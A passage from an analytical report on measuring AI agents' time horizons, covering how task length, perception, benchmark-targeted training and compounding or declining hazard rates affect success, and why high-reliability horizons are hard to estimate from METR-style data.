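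Length made very little difference. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, from an average of 60%. With a β of 0.8, as on METR's tasks, the same increase would lower it from 60% to about 19%. The effect was small but statistically significant in roughly half of the job families, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the rest.

The study's design may explain part of the contrast. The evaluators estimated the human times themselves, and errors in those estimates make any relationship between success and length look weaker. They also judged written answers by reading them, which makes a mistake deep inside a long answer easier to miss, whereas METR's scoring programs often run the agent's work to see whether it functions. Even so, the gap is so large that a horizon from METR's suite is a poor guide to this kind of work. If an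 agent's success barely depends on length, small changes in its average score will greatly change its 50% horizon.

### Knowledge that people have to look up

Tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for AI partly because people spend some of that time finding out things a model may already know. Suppose one two-hour task consists mainly of reading the manual for an unfamiliar programming library, and another consists of tracking down a fault by trial and error. A model that memorised the manual during training can skip most of the first task but has no such advantage on the second, so the first should be easier for it.

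METR provides some support for this. It says agents finish tasks faster than people partly because they "need to look up fewer things". But being faster doesn't establish that agents succeed more often on tasks that require a lot of research. A direct test would be to record what share of the human time on each task went into research and check whether agents succeeded more often where that share was high.

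Computers have had this kind of advantage before. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, repeats Tamay Besiroglu's observation that AI systems of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days if measured on chess. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, but it is still a useful warning against applying a horizon from one kind of task to another, since those chess programs could do little else. Ho also gives the more recent example of models that can quickly find information in texts that would take a person days to read.

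### Perception and using a computer

Other tasks are short for people because people see and react easily. In 2025, the main evidence came from OSWorld, a benchmark of simple jobs on a desktop computer. People completed about 73% of its tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems managed a little over 40%, according to Ho. METR reports that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined in the OSWorld paper. Inaccurate clicks can't be the whole explanation, because models had similarly short horizons on WebArena, where they can read a web page's structure instead of an image of it.

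Models have since become much better at these short tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a revised version of the original. The new benchmark has 108 tasks in programs such as email, banking and design software, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. The same model completed 20.6% of these tasks in its best set-up.

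If every task took the median time and the slope were the one METR borrowed in 2025, that score would imply a horizon of about 20 minutes. METR measured a horizon of 320 minutes for the older Claude Opus 4.5 on software. Even the 20-minute estimate may be too high, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes.

The researchers called a task easy for people if it took them less than 30 minutes, and easy for agents if five models averaged more than 70% of the available points. Only 11% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, while 44% were hard for agents, meaning the models averaged below 30%.

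One cause is timing. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement moves around the screen while the agent tries to close it. The agent takes a screenshot and correctly locates the close button, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. A person would close the advertisement without thinking, so it adds almost nothing to the time a human needs for the task but can stop the agent completely.

Length still matters on OSWorld 2.0, where no model in the breakdown by length completed a task longer than 163 minutes. But these agents also fail most of the short tasks, which length alone would not predict. The obstacles also differ between models. GPT-5.5 earned more partial credit than Opus 4.7 on tasks that require visual precision (51% against 44%), while Opus 4.7 did better on tasks that require asking the user for missing information (52% against 43%). The second comparison covers only six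 tasks, but both fit the earlier evidence that a task's difficulty depends partly on which agent attempts it.

### Training on the kinds of task in the suite

Agents may also do better on some tasks because developers have trained them on similar ones. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 argues that this directly affects METR's measurements. The 2025 suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the best models were then improving. METR had published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, and most of those in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on more tasks of those two kinds.

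The argument holds even if no one cheats. As shash42 points out, developers have their own reasons to work on machine learning and cybersecurity, and OpenAI has openly said that it targets such skills in its Codex coding models. An agent trained this way really would be better at those tasks, but it would not necessarily have improved as much at other two-hour jobs.

The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but none of two to four hours. The longer group had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. The author suspects that Anthropic had held back from training the model on hacking for safety reasons. This would explain the sudden drop, but it is a guess, and six tasks are too few to rule out bad luck.

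METR accepts much of the criticism. Replying to the post, a co-author of the original paper put the limited number and range of tasks near the top of his list of reasons people overrate the time horizon. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa explains why the problem is hard to avoid. Developers now train models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks that a program can score. Any task that METR can score automatically could also be used for training. To keep its suite from overstating the models' abilities, METR would need to build more realistic tasks than the developers use in training, which is difficult for a small organisation.

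The choice of tasks can introduce bias even without targeted training. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mainly makes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years. This favours kinds of work where developers expect progress. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, it concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them (METR, 2026).

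METR does not dismiss the overall trend as an illusion, because it found horizons growing at similar rates in several other domains, including computer use, where horizons were much shorter. Training on HCAST-like tasks is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole trend. As METR acknowledges, this is weaker evidence about work outside benchmarks, because nearly all of these benchmarks are easy to score and so easy to train on.

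There is less direct evidence for this cause than for the problems with perception. Researchers can watch an agent click on the wrong part of a screen, but outsiders can't see what developers trained a model on. A convincing test would compare a model before and after training on one kind of task and check whether its success on other tasks of equal length also rose.

### Two tasks of about an hour and a half

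A text-based task and a desktop task can each take a person about an hour and a half, yet differ widely in difficulty for AI. By the third quarter of 2025, leading models produced acceptable answers more than 70% of the time on the kind of text-based tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied. On the desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, the best agent tested in mid-2026 completed about one in five.

Some of this gap comes from the scoring. Mertens and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it was minimally sufficient, while OSWorld 2.0 requires an agent to pass every check, with an average of 27 per task. With partial credit, the same agent scored 54.8%. But the OSWorld 2.0 agent used a newer model, which should have narrowed the gap.

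To file an expense claim in one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent has to read the company's rules, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, find the employee's details in an earlier report and fill in an old-fashioned web form. A new email may change the claim while the agent is working on it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept track of much of the evidence, but by the time it submitted the claim, it had lost the exact daily allowances and the details of the attachments.

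## How failures accumulate within a long task

A long task gives an agent many chances to make mistakes like those in the expense claim. The simplest way to describe their effect is to treat the task as a series of steps that must all succeed.

### Compounding errors

If a task has n steps and the agent completes each one with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and almost no 1,000-step tasks.

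To find how many steps an agent can complete with probability s, set p^n = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln p = ln s, or

n = ln s / ln p

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the task length is about 69 steps. Raising p to 0.995 doubles it to 138. When p is close to 1, ln p is approximately −(1 − p), so the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length.

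*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of tasks models can complete grows exponentially. After per-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, a gain of only another quarter of a percentage point doubles the length again, to 277 steps. In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue that language models were "doomed" because their errors compound.

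The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success whatever happened before, and that a single error ruins the task. Real agents violate both assumptions. An agent that runs its program and reads the error message can often fix the mistake. Suppose it gets 99% of steps right and repairs half of its mistakes. Its effective success rate per step is then 99.5%, so its 50% length doubles to 138 steps even though it still makes mistakes at the same rate.

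Errors also cluster. An agent that misreads a data format at the start may get many later steps wrong for the same reason. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a 69-step run contains 0.69 errors on average. About half of runs have no errors if errors occur independently, but nearly 80% have none if errors come in groups of three, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer runs.

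The formula also doesn't distinguish bad luck from inability. An agent that never makes random mistakes, but for which 1% of all steps are impossible, would complete half of all 69-step tasks. An agent with a 1% chance of failing at any step would have the same success rate, but the first agent would complete the same half every time. GPT-5's results agreed across runs on two-thirds of tasks near its horizon, so its failures on long tasks can't come mainly from independent random mistakes. Many of those tasks probably contain something it reliably gets wrong.

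### The half-life model

Steps are hard to count in real work, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced them with human time. He borrowed the idea of a hazard from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. An agent's hazard is the rate at which it goes on to fail, given that it hasn't failed yet. If the hazard is the same throughout a task, the success curve is

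S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, as before. This is the formula for radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why being able to do a day's work doesn't imply being able to do two.

Under the model, a 60-minute task has the same chance of success whether it is divided into six 10-minute pieces or into a 20-minute piece followed by forty 1-minute pieces. The minutes measure how long the task takes a human, as with METR's horizon.

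Ord drew half-life curves over METR's 2025 results for six agents. His curves matched the data better than METR's for some agents and worse for others, and he considered the two roughly tied overall. He preferred his model because it is simpler, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two, but he left a formal statistical comparison to later work.

One test of the half-life model is its prediction that an AI's 80% horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which is within the margin of error. However, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, not about three times shorter as the model predicts. So success on METR's tasks falls off earlier, and then more gradually, than it would under a constant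 hazard.

People's results depart further from the model. On METR's tasks, people succeeded about 50% of the time when the task took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, this would drop to about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also gave another explanation, that the curve mixes people of different abilities. Weaker people fail on short tasks, so success on long tasks depends mostly on the stronger ones, and the average falls more slowly than it would for any single person.

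### Evidence for a falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more adjustable number. Engineers use it for the lifetimes of machine parts. Written with the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

The exponent κ (kappa) describes how the hazard changes during the task. If κ is 1, the formula reduces to the half-life model. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that gets past the start of a task is increasingly likely to finish. With κ = 0.6, for example, the hazard falls by about 24% each time the completed work, measured in human time, doubles.

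The table compares these curves with METR's for an agent with a two-hour horizon.

| Human time of the task | Half-life model | Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97% | 90% | 93% |
| 21 minutes | 89% | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 11.3 hours | 2% | 14% | 20% |
| 40 hours | about one in a million | 1.5% | 8% |

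Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model he tested, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. The human value was about 0.37, which means that people's hazard falls faster. He took this to suggest that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas models keep making random errors throughout. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. After METR released its new task suite, he reran the analysis and reached the same conclusions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 now had about the same overall hazard as people, but still a higher κ.

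Hamilton warns against reading too much into these values. The data are limited, the fit has to estimate two related numbers at once, and older models failed so early that their κ means little. The Weibull curve also isn't clearly better than METR's. Each curve was the better fit for seven language models, and an analysis of all the models together slightly favoured METR's.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped his assumption of a constant hazard rate because every model had a κ significantly below 1, which means the hazard rate falls during a task. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The falling hazard rate meant that his half-life model had been too pessimistic about tasks longer than an agent's horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones.

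He was still puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A low, human-like κ would produce this pattern, so he had expected to see one, but the model's κ was similar to other models'. He wasn't sure why, but suggested that the data for any single model might be too sparse and noisy. He also considered the curves' success rates for very short and very long tasks deeply uncertain. At 99% reliability, the Weibull curve gives a horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does.

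### Why the success curve can't settle the question

Zhao argues that none of this shows that the hazard falls within a task. His argument has four steps:

1. METR observes each task at only one length. Its success curve compares short tasks with other, longer tasks, and never the start of a task with its end.
2. Tasks can differ in how much risk each minute of human time carries for the agent.
3. If they do, averaging over them makes the hazard appear to fall, even if it is constant within every task.
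4. This explanation can reproduce METR's curve exactly whenever β is 1 or less, and the Weibull curve whenever κ is 1 or less. The shape of the curve therefore can't rule it out.

To see how the third step works, suppose that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 8 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard within each task. Its average success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 39% on three-hour tasks. If we treat these averages as a single process, the hazard appears to fall, with a 42% chance of failure in the first hour, 23% in the second if the agent survives the first, and 13% in the third if it survives the second. This happens because the agent has almost no chance on the longer tasks of the riskier kind, so nearly all of the remaining successes come from the safer kind, where the hazard is always low.

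Statisticians have known this effect for decades from the study of human mortality, and it is the same one that Ord used to explain the human results. He had even noted in a footnote in 2025 that it could apply to tasks. Zhao adds a precise statement of what the curve can and cannot rule out. In his model, the agent's chance of completing task i is

p_i = exp(−Z_i × (t_i/c)^k)

where Z_i is the task's riskiness, t_i is its human time, and c is a fixed unit of time. The exponent k has the same role within a single task that κ has for the whole curve: the hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if it equals 1 and rises if it is above 1. Zhao proves that a success curve with slope β is compatible with every k from β upwards. With a β of 0.8, the hazard could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and the curve would look exactly the same. Similarly, a Weibull fit with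 κ = 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying riskiness, the Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, below the values that Hamilton reported for the leading models.

This is a mathematical result and doesn't depend on METR's data. It removes Ord's main reason for abandoning his model, because if tasks varied in riskiness for every agent, every agent would have a κ below 1. The differences between tasks of equal length show that riskiness does vary.

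#### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice gives information that the success curve doesn't, because both runs share the task's riskiness. If the runs are otherwise independent, the chance that both succeed is p_i², and squaring p_i doubles the quantity inside the exponential. Making the task 2^(1/k) times longer also doubles it. So two successes on a task of length t are as likely, on average, as one success on a task of length 2^(1/k) × t.

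Doing a one-hour task twice means going through the first hour twice, while a two-hour task includes a first hour and a second hour. If the hazard is constant, the two are equally risky. If the second hour is safer than the first, repeating the first hour is riskier than continuing. With k = 0.8, where the hazard falls over time, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a 2.4-hour task. With k = 2, where the hazard rises, the equivalent task lasts only 1.4 hours.

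The estimate of k is higher when runs agree more. On METR's original suite, requiring four successes shortens the horizon by a factor of about 2.3. This factor should equal 4^(1/k), which gives a k of about 1.6.

Zhao estimated 1/k for each model in METR's two public data releases, so a value below one indicates a rising hazard. He found no model whose 95% interval lay entirely above one. In other words, he found no evidence of a falling hazard, although the intervals were often too wide to exclude one. For the leading models, which he defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below one:

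| Runs and tasks in the analysis | Original suite | Current suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks on which METR timed people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not available | 0 of 6 |

The result for the original suite is fairly stable, although that release has only five leading models. Pairs from different batches matter most in that suite, because the test for shared conditions within a batch was too imprecise to rule out an effect on pairs from the same batch.

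In the current suite, the answer depends on whether METR timed people or estimated how long they would take. Smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, which would explain some of the lost results, but the estimates also change. The median of 1/k across all models is 0.66 for the full suite, 0.78 for tasks on which METR timed people and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. Both subsets give higher values than the full suite, although the sets of models differ somewhat, so combining the two kinds of task may produce part of the apparent rise. METR only estimated the human times for most of the longest tasks, so longer tasks are more likely to have estimated times. Zhao suggests two possible causes, a mix of tasks that changes with length and errors in the human times, but he has not confirmed either.

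All of these estimates rest on assumptions that METR's data can't verify:

- Runs of the same task are independent, or at least runs from different batches are.
- Long tasks have the same spread of riskiness per minute as short ones.
- The success curve has the shape that METR assumes. Fithian and Nguyen found that it doesn't between 2 and 30 minutes, although dropping tasks shorter than 8 minutes left Zhao's count for the current suite at nine of ten.
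- A task that takes a person an hour is like the first hour of a longer task. Without this assumption, k doesn't describe how risk changes during a task at all.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept. If it is false, k may exceed 1 only because difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time does.

Even if the hazard does rise, the agent may not be getting worse as it goes on. The imaginary agent for which 1% of steps are impossible either always fails a given task or never does. This perfect agreement between runs pushes the estimate of 1/k towards zero, which in Zhao's model is the most steeply rising hazard possible. Yet the agent is as competent at the end of a task as at the beginning, and stops only because it reaches an impossible step. High agreement between GPT-5's runs could produce a low 1/k for the same reason.

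Zhao's paper is also a single-author preprint, and he reports many intervals without correcting for their number. He states that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote and checked the code, and that he checked the proofs and results himself. The objection to inferring a falling hazard from the curve follows from well-established results in statistics, so it is much better supported than the claim that the hazard rises. Researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths to find out what happens within it.

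### Making the same task longer

Sinha and colleagues designed a task so simple that length is almost the only source of difficulty. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. It doesn't need to plan or to know anything it hasn't been given.

The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning first. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best one, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in less than half of its attempts.

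Compounding alone would produce some decline, but the models also became less accurate from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop in accuracy wasn't just the result of earlier wrong totals carrying forward.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so the length of the history explained some of their decline. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers increased, accuracy fell in the large models too. They call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue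 text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a history full of errors may be another error.

This is direct evidence of a hazard that rises within a task. However, the effect disappeared when the models could think before answering. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or that the models worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the history. Telling non-thinking models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

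Thinking also let models do far more steps in a single turn. The table gives the largest number of additions for which each model's final sum was right at least 80% of the time.

| Model, 2025 | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without thinking | no more than 6 |

If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never corrected any, its result would imply about one error per 10,000 steps. Its record on real software tasks is far worse, so arithmetic slips of this kind probably explain few of its failures on those tasks.

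Leading models now routinely think before answering, so self-conditioning in this form is less of a concern for them, although the remedy was tested only on Qwen3. Real work may also be more prone to a rising hazard than adding numbers is, because a model can ignore a wrong total in a conversation but not a file it overwrote an hour earlier. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, and acknowledge that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

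#### Longer tasks in realistic settings

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened short tasks in more realistic settings, either by inserting extra necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. The study collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both released in 2025.

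Success fell in all four settings, usually with a sharp drop after a small number of extensions. For the robot tasks, Wang and colleagues give the average and standard deviation over three passes through the same tasks:

| Length of the robot tasks | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% ± 6 | 96% ± 6 |
| Second level | 41% ± 17 | 26% ± 6 |
| Third level | 26% ± 23 | 11% ± 11 |
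| Longest | 7% ± 6 | 4% ± 6 |

The initial drop is much too large for simple compounding to explain. An agent that succeeds 93% of the time on a short task would have to attempt about 12 in a row before its chance of completing them all fell to 41%. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the same calculation gives about 36. Yet Wang and colleagues describe agents failing completely after as few as three sequential steps. The longer tasks must therefore have been harder in some other way, perhaps because each movement limits what the arms can do next.

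The agents also could not recover from mistakes, because they wrote a complete plan from a list of object positions and the simulator then carried it out. An agent that could look at the cubes after each movement might do much better, so these figures are weak evidence of how quickly agents fail when they can see the results of their actions.

Results varied most at the intermediate lengths. All the averages are multiples of 1/27, which suggests nine tasks attempted three times each. If so, GPT-5-mini's figures for the third level mean that it solved four of the nine tasks in one pass, three in another and none in the remaining pass. Someone who ran only one pass could have concluded that the model had either moderate ability or none.

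For the website and operating-system results, Wang and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in an initial test. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so its success rate would have fallen somewhat on a second attempt even without any extra steps.

A language model then sorted the failed runs into seven types. Problems that arose while carrying out the task accounted for 72.5%: faulty planning, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment, and early mistakes that spread. The other 27.5% came from limited memory, ignoring instructions that were still in view, and false assumptions. These shares combine tasks of all lengths, so they can't confirm Wang and colleagues' conclusion that planning and memory failures become more common as tasks get longer. The labels are partly a matter of judgement. On 40 failed runs, two experts had an agreement score of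 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's agreement score with one expert was 0.84.

One run on a shopping website shows how an early mistake can persist. The agent had to find the total of a customer's latest cancelled order. It opened the list of orders but left for the video games category without reading the list, then came back and did the same thing. At step 32 it found the right total, $365.42, and said it would report this after visiting the video games category. It never did, because it kept repeating its earlier behaviour until it ran out of steps at 60.

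#### Decline within a run

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested more models but older or smaller ones, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and several open Llama and Qwen models. In three of the four kinds of task, models followed instructions to keep account balances, track a variable or edit a string of text. In the fourth, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links using a tool that revealed only the next link.

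In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the formula p^n described the decline better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. Yet within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. A success curve can therefore look like simple compounding even when accuracy per step changes during the task, which supports Zhao's point that one can infer little from the curve about what happens within a task.

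The falling accuracy does not prove that the agents became more error-prone. In the account-balance task, a single wrong balance can make all later ones wrong, so if Mittal scored steps against the true balance, accuracy would fall even for an agent with a constant error rate. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered after their first error, which occurred on average about a third of the way through.

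The hidden-chain task had the sharpest declines:

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

For the strongest models, success fell faster than compounding would produce. With compounding, Qwen2.5 72B would have followed 16 links about 76% of the time (0.87²), but it succeeded only 13% of the time. However, the percentages are consistent with only about 15 attempts each, and Qwen2.5 7B's success rate rose between 4 and 16 links, which is hard to explain except by noise or a quirk of the test.

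Mittal's projections for real benchmarks are not usable, because the paper predicts 42% success on eight-step tasks from an accuracy of 0.61 per step, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. The results also don't establish how current agents behave, because every model in the study is at least a generation behind those in METR's recent measurements.

The study's most useful experiment separated the number of steps from the amount of text the agent had to keep in view. When Mittal shortened the conversation history but kept the same number of steps, success fell faster as tasks got longer. Sinha and colleagues, however, found that removing the history helped non-thinking models. The two results are compatible. Keeping a running total requires only the latest figure, so deleting the rest of the history removes past errors without losing needed information. In Mittal's tasks, a shorter history also removed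 the agents' own earlier reasoning.

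## Why high reliability is hard to infer from average success

Researchers don't yet know whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as a task proceeds. This uncertainty hardly affects the 50% horizon, which they can estimate fairly directly from agents' results on tasks of about that length. But it matters a great deal to anyone who needs an agent to succeed 95% or 99% of the time.

### What success rate a use requires

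The success rate that a use requires (its reliability level) depends on how easily someone can check the result, how serious an error would be, and whether the agent can try again.

Suppose a person takes H hours to do a task by hand and C hours to check an agent's result, and the agent's run takes almost none of the person's time. Delegating the task then takes the person C hours, plus H more if the agent fails and the person has to do the work. This saves time on average if the agent's success rate is above C/H. An agent with a 50% success rate is therefore worth using on a two-hour task if checking takes less than an hour. If checking takes 96 minutes, the agent has to succeed more than 80% of the time.

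If nobody checks the result, what matters is the cost of an unnoticed error, L. Delegation pays only if the success rate is above 1 − H/L:

| Cost of an unnoticed error | Success rate required |
|---|---|
| 5 times the cost of doing the task | 80% |
| 20 times | 95% |
| 100 times | 99% |

In the last row, an error on a two-hour task takes 200 hours to fix. People make mistakes too, so the required success rate is lower by their own error rate. Thomas Kwa, in a January 2026 note for METR, puts the requirement at 98% or more for some tasks that are hard to check and where reliability is critical. The requirement also rises when tasks are combined. If a job consists of ten tasks that must all succeed, an agent with a 95% success rate on each completes the job 60% of the time. It needs 99% on each to reach 90% overall.

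Retrying reduces the reliability an agent needs when failures can be recognised and reversed, but it becomes expensive on long tasks. If the risk of failure is constant over time and attempts are independent, an agent with a two-hour horizon needs an average of two attempts to complete a two-hour task and 16 to complete an eight-hour one. A person has to check each attempt, and *On economics of A S I agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human checking, rather than computing, is the main cost on complex tasks. Some attempts are expensive even when they succeed, and a commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives the example of using an AI to move a large ship.

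### Three curves through the same point

The table shows how short a task must be for an agent with a two-hour horizon to reach each success rate, according to the three curves from the previous section.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve, β = 0.8 | Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 | Longest divided by shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 21 minutes | 18 minutes | 2.1 |
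| 95% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 5.7 |
| 99% | 1.7 minutes | 23 seconds | 6 seconds | 17 |

METR's curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^0.8), equals 0.99 when (t/h)^0.8 = 0.01/0.99, or 1/99. Raising both sides to the power 1.25 (1/0.8) gives t/h = (1/99)^1.25, or about 0.0032. With h at 120 minutes, t is 0.38 minutes, or 23 seconds.

Even if METR's curve has the right shape, estimating the 99% horizon requires knowing β very precisely. Raising β from 0.8 to 1 increases the 80% horizon from 21 to 30 minutes, but it more than triples the 99% horizon, from 23 to 73 seconds.

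It is hard to tell from data which curve is right. On one-minute tasks, the predicted success rates are 99.4% for the constant hazard, 97.9% for METR's curve and 96.2% for the Weibull curve. Reliably distinguishing the last two would take several hundred independent one-minute tasks. The shortest tasks in METR's suite are also very different from the long ones. A 99% horizon of 6 or 23 seconds would be estimated from single-step tasks such as picking out a file name, which provide little evidence of whether an agent can avoid mistakes while repairing a large program.

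All the values grow in proportion to the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizons are 14 minutes, 3 minutes, and 50 seconds. The first two fall in the range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so a tiny change in success rate there would correspond to a large change in task length.

In an October preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon*, Mahendrakar (2026) compares a constant hazard, steps that become less reliable as a task goes on, and METR's curve. The preprint's full title, as cited by Zhao, states that which of the three is right barely affects the 50% trend but affects every high-reliability forecast. Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators attempt each task repeatedly and publish how success rates are distributed across tasks.

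A rough calculation shows how much the choice among the three curves above affects forecasts of high reliability. Suppose all three have the same 50% horizon, which starts at two hours and doubles every four months, and each curve keeps its shape. The 99% horizon then reaches one hour after about 20 months with a constant hazard, 29 months with METR's curve and 37 months with the Weibull curve.

### Why the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement

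METR calculates its published 80% horizons from the same two-parameter curve as its 50% horizons. Kwa warns in his January note that better performance on long tasks can therefore lower an agent's 80% horizon.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1, which gives it an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Its successor does much better on tasks of ten hours or more, but no better on short ones. The best-fitting curve might now have a 50% horizon of three hours and a β of 0.7, because success falls off more gradually as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on this curve drops to 25 minutes, even though the new agent is no worse at anything.

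Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve that can bend separately at the top and bottom. He says METR hasn't used one because the 80% horizon was originally an afterthought, the method had to be easy to understand, the suite has too few tasks to fit many more parameters, and METR already runs about 300,000 fits to calculate its confidence intervals.

Fithian and Nguyen's flexible curve partly compensates for the shortage of tasks, because results from all AI systems help to fit it. Around the 80% level, it performed better than the simpler shared-slope method under all three ways of weighting the tasks. However, fitting the flexible curve this way requires assuming that it has the same shape for every system.

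### Typical tasks and average tasks

The meaning of an 80% horizon is also ambiguous when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gives two definitions. The "typical" horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of randomly drawn tasks of that length, including the unusually easy and hard ones.

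An agent's average success rate equals its chance of success on a task of middle difficulty when that chance is 50%, but is lower when that chance is above 50%. For example, an agent might face three equally common kinds of 20-minute task and have an 80% chance of success on the middle kind. The other two are easier and harder by two units on the ability scale, so its chances on them are 97% and 35%. Its average success rate is only 71%, because easier tasks can raise its chance by at most 20 percentage points, while harder ones can lower it by up to 80. If its chance on the middle kind were 50%, the gain and loss would cancel out.

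The size of the gap depends on how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Moss analysed METR's data with a model in which each task has its own difficulty, and estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer. A task two standard deviations harder is as hard as a typical task about 23 times longer. With this much variation, the two 80% horizons differ by roughly a factor of ten or more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the average one was 0.8 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes.

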